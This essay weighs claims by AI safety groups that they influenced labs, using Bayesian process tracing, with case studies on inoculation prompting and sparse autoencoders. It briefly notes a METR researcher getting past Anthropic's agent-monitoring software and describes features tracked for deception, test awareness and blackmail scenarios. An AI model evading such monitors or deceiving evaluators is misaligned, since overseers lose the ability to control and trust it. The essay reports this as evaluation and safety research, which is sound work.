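Three recent reports show how much the backing for such claims can vary: METR's for March to June 2026, GovAI's on 2025, and a review of 2025 by Adam Beaumont, the director of UK AISI. The table also includes a broader claim from METR's website.

| Claim | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| METR: others, including at least one government unit, can use its testing platform, Hawk | METR alone, and it names no lab |
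| METR: many AI developers have adopted policies built on an idea it prototyped | Anthropic, for its own policy. A third party confirms that such policies have spread, but not why |
| GovAI: it gave frontier companies expert advice on their safety frameworks | GovAI alone |
| Beaumont: UK AISI helped to fix vulnerabilities found with OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, in detail, for its own systems |

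METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June contains almost no claims that a lab changed anything. METR wrote it for donors and emphasises its access to the most capable internal models at four companies and what it learned from them. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic and got past the software that monitors the company's AI agents, but METR doesn't say that Anthropic then improved the software. Perhaps Anthropic didn't, or METR couldn't say so, or METR thought donors would care more about the finding than the response.

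GovAI's claim is plausible, but GovAI names no company and describes no resulting change, possibly because it promised confidentiality. Giving feedback doesn't show influence, since a company could have read it and changed nothing. Low-scoring REF case studies often had this problem, describing meetings and publicity at length without showing what had changed as a result.

METR's claim about safety policies has better support. These policies commit a company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, as METR was then called, were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy is dated 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own explanation of the idea, *Responsible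 Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Someone who compared only the dates would conclude that METR got the idea from Anthropic.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. That supports the word "many" in METR's claim, but doesn't show that METR was the cause. Anthropic's policy also mentions proposals from the UK, the EU and the US as an influence. Later adopters may have copied competitors or prepared for regulation. GovAI expects much of its risk management work to be about how companies can comply with new rules in California, New York and the EU.

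Influence can also fade. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite that took effect in February, is the fifth version since 2023. METR's claim that it influenced the first version would still be true even if Anthropic eventually dropped everything it had taken from METR.

### Why a lab's confirmation isn't decisive

Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reports that UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in their safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had described its part in September, saying it had received more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI. Some led to product fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of its misuse classifiers. OpenAI also wrote that it fixed, within one business day, a security problem that CAISI had found.

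These statements are specific enough to be proven wrong. If OpenAI had taken three weeks to fix the problem, people at CAISI would probably know. But OpenAI also wrote that the work had led to "meaningful improvements" in its safeguards, a claim that would be hard to disprove. A company risks little by giving this kind of praise, which pleases a government partner and makes the company look open, whether or not its engineers did much with the findings.

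Suppose a lab publicly praises 90% of the outside groups whose work changed something and 60% of those whose work changed nothing. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it should raise a reader's estimate that a group changed something from 20% to only 27%. Suppose the lab also describes a specific change for 30% of the groups that changed something and, by mistake or exaggeration, for 1% of those that didn't. Such a description has a likelihood ratio of 30, so it should raise the same estimate from 20% to 88%. These figures are invented, but a lab that names a specific change gives outsiders something to check.

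Counting the sources that agree can also mislead. UK AISI published *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* on the same day that the companies posted their accounts, so the parties had evidently coordinated. CyberScoop, a news site, then reported what the companies had written. Its story was not independent confirmation that the fixes had worked, though a reader could count two companies, a government institute and a journalist in agreement.

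The best evidence may come from comparing documents before and after outsiders criticise them. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, one from 11 February and one it received on 3 March. It published both reviews, explained how they differed, and said it expected the public report to change accordingly.

METR did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In the original review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anyone can check whether a later version of the report still contains that mistake. If Anthropic corrected it soon after the review, METR would have a strong claim to have caused that small correction.

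METR still concluded in its updated review that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's planned changes didn't resolve METR's main objection. "Anthropic revised its report after our review" could be a true statement in a progress report, but most readers would think the review had more influence than it did.

### How to make a claim more credible

The most useful number a safety group could add to its annual report is the total number of recommendations it made to labs. If it made 20 and knows of two that led to changes, it should publish both numbers. It should also say how many of the other 18 the labs rejected and how many it lost track of, because labs may have acted on some of the latter. If confidentiality prevents the group from naming the labs, it can still publish the totals.

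Reporting failures needn't scare donors away. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR told donors that its method for measuring how much AI speeds up programmers was "now unreliable", partly because some developers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI. It also reported correcting a modelling error. These were problems with METR's research, but a group could be just as plain about a recommendation that every lab ignored. Funders could make this easier by asking every grantee for such an example, so that the honest ones don't look worse.

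A group should also write down its claim before asking a lab to confirm it. Suppose a group believes its test led a lab to delay a launch, but when asked, the lab says the test was "a valuable input". If the group then reports only that the lab valued its work, outsiders won't learn that the lab declined to confirm the original claim. If the group had given a funder a dated copy of that claim beforehand, the funder could see how much weaker the reported one was. The group should publish the lab's answer even if it is "no comment".

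Finally, the group should ask the lab what it would otherwise have done, as the REF asks universities to explain. For example, someone could ask OpenAI whether its own testers were already investigating the problem that CAISI found. Making a change just a month earlier would hardly matter if the change were a new format for risk reports, but it could matter a lot if it closed a security hole that attackers were looking for.

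## How can several weak signs be combined into one judgement?

Hires, citations and traces in code seldom prove influence on their own, so a reader who finds several needs a way to combine them. Political scientists have a similar problem when they ask why a particular government signed a treaty, because they can't observe what would have happened without the lobby group that claims credit. Many of them use process tracing, a method for testing causal claims in a single case. The researcher writes down the rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for it. According to *Process tracing for program evaluation*, the method has been common in political science for decades, and its most notable recent development is the explicit use of Bayesian logic. Researchers who use this logic multiply the odds of an explanation by likelihood ratios for the evidence.

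### Hoop tests and smoking guns

A hoop test is one that a true claim must pass. If a suspect committed a burglary in London, for example, she must have been in London that night. An alibi in Paris clears her, but being in London is only weak evidence of guilt, since millions of other people were there too.

A smoking-gun test is one that a false claim would rarely pass. BetterEvaluation, a website for people who evaluate programmes, explains the name with the example of a murder suspect holding a recently fired gun. Passing the test is strong evidence for the claim, but failing it weakens the case only a little, because most murderers are not found holding the gun.

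Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, treats passing a hoop test as necessary for a claim and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient. People easily mix the two up. In a report from EBA (2021), a Swedish body that studies foreign aid, the author recalls that workshop participants kept confusing them, which was one reason for putting the method into explicit probabilities. With invented figures, the difference looks like this:

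| Test | Chance of the sign if the lab uses the method | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio if the sign appears | Ratio if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking-gun test | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.8 |

Few signs from AI labs are as clear-cut as either row, but each resembles one more than the other.

| Sign | Closest test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The lab started using the method after it could have heard of the research | Hoop test, for the claim that the method came from there | Nobody borrows an idea before meeting it |
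| A system card names an outside safety test | Hoop test, though a loose one | Labs often name the outside tests they run |
| A lab document reports using a training method | Smoking gun | Labs rarely report this falsely, but they leave many methods out |
| A staff member describes the use unprompted | Smoking gun | People on other teams would seldom mention it, and people on the right team may forget or be unable to talk |
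| A departing employee names the method | Smoking gun | Hardly any departure essay mentions methods at all |
| The lab's code requires the outside software | Smoking gun, of moderate strength | Somebody installed it, perhaps for a side experiment, while private use leaves no trace |
| A lab paper cites the work | Smoking gun, weak unless the paper reports use | Authors cite many papers that they never use |
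| The lab hired the researcher | Smoking gun, very weak | Labs hire people for many reasons and can use a method without its inventor |
| The researcher or funder says the lab used it | Smoking gun, weak | They benefit from saying so |

Almost everything an outsider can observe is smoking-gun evidence, meaning that finding it raises belief in a claim but not finding it barely lowers that belief. Someone who collects only this kind of evidence will nearly always end up more confident than when she began. Ruling a claim out takes a hoop test, which the claim must pass to remain plausible, and the most useful one is usually a check of dates.

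### A worked example

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a lab uses a certain outside method to train its released models. Every figure in this example is a guess. She starts by thinking there is a 10% chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds three signs.

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The lab hired the inventor | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
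| A lab paper cites the work | 1.5 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| The lab's public code requires the inventor's software | 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |

The reader then notices that the inventor wrote the citing paper herself after joining the lab. Researchers nearly always cite their own earlier work, whether or not their new employer uses it. Once the reader knows about the hire, the citation adds no further evidence, so its ratio falls to 1. The odds drop to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

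Multiplying ratios works only if each one takes account of the signs already counted. For the citation, the reader should ask how much more likely it is if the lab uses the method than if it doesn't, given that the inventor already works there. The same question applies to the code. If the inventor also wrote the program that requires her software, the ratio for the dependency might fall from 4 to 1.5, and the result would be only 25%. Suppose the change log shows that someone else wrote the program, so the ratio stays at 4.

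Finally, the reader finds a member of the training team who had no part in the research or in hiring the inventor. This person confirms that the team used the method, and says on which model and roughly when. If such a specific answer is 10 times as likely when the lab uses the method as when it doesn't, the odds become 80 to 9, a probability of about 90%.

All of these guesses could be wrong, so it is worth changing them to see what happens.

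| What changes | Before the confirmation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 90% |
| Starting belief is 5% | 30% | 81% |
| Starting belief is 20% | 67% | 95% |
| Ratio for the code is 2 | 31% | 82% |
| Ratio for the confirmation is 3 | 47% | 73% |
| Start at 5%, with ratios of 1.25 (hire), 2 (code) and 3 (confirmation) | 12% | 28% |

Changing one guess at a time leaves the final answer above 70%, but if all the guesses are slightly too optimistic, correcting them lowers it from 90% to 28%. The confirmation has the largest effect in the main calculation, so an hour spent finding the right person to ask is probably more useful than a day spent looking for another citation.

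The starting belief is the hardest number to defend, because nobody outside the labs knows what share of published safety methods they use. *Bayesian Answers* uses a medical test to explain why this number matters. The more common an illness is, the more likely it is that someone who tests positive has it. A reader can at least run the calculation from both 5% and 20% and see whether her decision changes. A funder deciding whether to renew a grant may make the same choice whether the answer is 81% or 95%.

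She should also count what she looked for and didn't find. If she checked seven other places and each empty result has a ratio of 0.95, they multiply the odds by about 0.7, which lowers the 47% to 38%. Even the 90% covers only whether the lab uses the method, not where the lab got it or what it would have done otherwise.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reduces unwanted generalisation by asking a model to misbehave during training. It is a good test of this way of combining weak signs, because Anthropic later revealed when it had started using the technique.

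In mid-October 2025, an outsider had only the two papers and a few facts about the people behind them. The paper by Wichers and colleagues lists 11 authors: two Anthropic fellows, five MATS scholars, two Anthropic staff (Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks), and two people from Redwood Research and Constellation, another AI safety organisation. Wichers ran the main experiments, and three of the MATS scholars built the first proof of concept. Tan and colleagues listed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), two universities and UK AISI as their affiliations. The two groups said in a joint announcement that they had learned of each other too late to merge their projects, so they coordinated the name and the release instead.

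The usual signs would have been weak. Anthropic hadn't hired Tan, who joined CLR's staff after its summer fellowship. There was no software dependency, and the two papers cited each other only as concurrent work. The strongest sign was that two Anthropic employees had advised one of the teams. With ratios of 3 for the advising and 0.83 for the missing hire (again, guesses), a reader who started at 10% would have reached about 22%.

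In November, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had used inoculation prompting on "a significant subset of our coding environments" since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The system card for those two models is from May 2025, so the company had been using the technique for at least five months before either paper appeared. This one case doesn't prove that the reader's 22% was a bad estimate, but it fits the general pattern that a lab can use a simple idea for months without producing any of the signs that outsiders watch for. Searching Anthropic's documents for the technique's name wouldn't have helped either, because the name only became public in October.

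The November card also shows how a strong citation can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude 4 before either paper existed, so it could not have got the method from the papers themselves. Yet the card names the technique, specifies where Anthropic used it and cites both papers, so someone who read only that passage could reasonably conclude that the method came from Tan, Wichers or both. The experiments are further evidence against that conclusion. Both teams had tested the technique only in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and left reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, for later. Anthropic was already using the technique in reinforcement learning. The fellows' advisers may even have suggested the project because of something the company was doing, in which case the influence ran from the lab to the paper.

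Outside research may still have influenced Anthropic. The emergent misalignment paper, with its finding about educational prompts, appeared in February 2025, early enough to influence Claude 4, though perhaps only just. Africa and Holmes also mention two earlier related methods, control codes from 2019 and a 2023 method that tags training text as good or bad. Both teach a model to associate a kind of behaviour with a label. In 2025 another team published a version for reinforcement learning, and a different team pushed a model's internal activations towards a bad trait during training so that the model wouldn't learn it. When several groups reach similar ideas within a year, independent discovery should count as a likely explanation from the start.

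Outside research could also have improved a technique that the lab already had. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best provoke the bad behaviour before training usually work best as inoculation, which gives engineers an easy way to choose one. The dates don't rule out the narrower claim that Anthropic adopted this rule. The November card mentions a rather general instruction, which encouraged the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria. In the fellows' experiment on restaurant reviews, specific instructions worked better. This is slight evidence that Anthropic wasn't following the fellows' advice for that instruction, though it was training a far larger model in a different way.

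Tan's paper is also an example of signs that share a source. MATS lists it as a fellow's work, and UK AISI lists it among its own research. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) states, "We led work on inoculation prompting", in an appeal for $400,000. All three descriptions are fair, because the authors had ties to all three organisations. But a reader who applied a ratio of 1.5 to each description would raise a 10% estimate to 27%. Because all three describe the same paper, the ratio should be applied only once, which gives 14%. CLR is careful to call Anthropic's research "concurrent and follow-up work", but a hurried donor might take "follow-up" to mean that Anthropic had adopted CLR's method.

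The same caution applies to Dubiński and colleagues and to Africa and Holmes, who report that Anthropic uses the technique. Both reports rely on Anthropic's own documents, so more papers repeating the claim would add almost no evidence.

### Sparse autoencoders

The November system card also documents a use of sparse autoencoders, a way to find interpretable features inside a model. *Position* (2025), a paper subtitled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explains how they work. An autoencoder is a small neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. A sparse autoencoder may use a list much longer than the input, but for any one input nearly all the numbers must be zero. One common version gets this result by training the network to minimise

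**loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the list)**

where λ sets how heavily the trainer penalises non-zero numbers. For a language model, the input is the model's internal activity as it reads a piece of text. Each number in the list is a feature, and with luck it is active only when the text involves one recognisable idea, such as flattery.

In September 2023, five outside researchers published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which reported features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. In October, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the same basic approach to a small language model. Hoagy Cunningham, one of the five, later joined Anthropic and co-wrote its May 2024 paper about finding features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

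The order of events weakens what would otherwise look like a clear case of a lab taking up outside research. By 2024, an observer could see a published method, a lab paper using it and a hire. But Anthropic published before Cunningham arrived, and a team of more than 20 authors could hardly have done the whole study in the few weeks after the outside paper came out. The order of the papers is also easy to miss. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) dates both to October 2023 in its reference list because it cites the conference version of the outside paper.

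The dates still allow Anthropic to have got the idea earlier from Lee Sharkey, another of the five, who described early results with sparse autoencoders in a public post in December 2022. But both groups also drew on the same older work. Researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on images by 2011, and in September 2022 Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, about how a model can pack more features into its activity than it has dimensions. The outside paper presents its method as a way to undo that packing. It also adopts the Anthropic researchers' goal of a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model won't deceive anyone. If anything, the clearest documented influence runs from the lab to the outsiders. With so much shared background, the two teams could easily have chosen the same tool independently.

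Shared software can also mislead about the direction of influence. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. SAELens, a library from outside researchers, can load them. A search would find this link between a lab and an outside tool, but it is mainly evidence that outsiders use the lab's work.

Gemma Scope was also good evidence that Google DeepMind took the method seriously. In March 2025, however, the company's interpretability team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to use them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and simpler classifiers trained directly on the model's activity had done better. The earlier signs correctly showed what the team was doing in 2024, so a judgement about uptake needs a date as well as a probability.

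The judgement also needs to name a lab. Suppose a reader thought Google DeepMind and Anthropic were each 70% likely to use sparse autoencoders to assess their next big model, and then Google DeepMind announced disappointing results with the method. If a company that was going to use the method was a fifth as likely to make that announcement as one that wasn't, the estimate for Google DeepMind should fall to about 32%. For Anthropic, a rival's disappointing result is weaker evidence, and the ratio might be 0.8, which would lower the estimate only to 65%. A reader who treated "the labs" as a single adopter would have concluded that neither was likely to use the method.

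Eight months later, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 described several uses of features in its alignment assessment. Staff compared snapshots from different stages of training and inspected the ten features whose activity had risen most. In scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, a feature for storytelling prose had become more active, possibly because the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction, though Anthropic calls the significance unclear. Staff also tracked chosen features during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial rise in those for deception or for awareness of being tested. They also found that a feature for goal-directed AI behaviour was active very often on an inoculation prompt, which connects the two cases.

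This is use in evaluation, a step up from research, although these observations alone don't show that a feature changed Anthropic's decision to release the model. It is also compatible with Google DeepMind's result. *Position* recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody knew to look for. Anthropic's comparison of snapshots was an open-ended search of that kind, while Google DeepMind's test was about harmful intent, a concept the team had already chosen. A method that one lab drops for one job may still be useful to another lab for a different job, so an announcement like Google DeepMind's should lower a reader's estimate most for the job the team tested.
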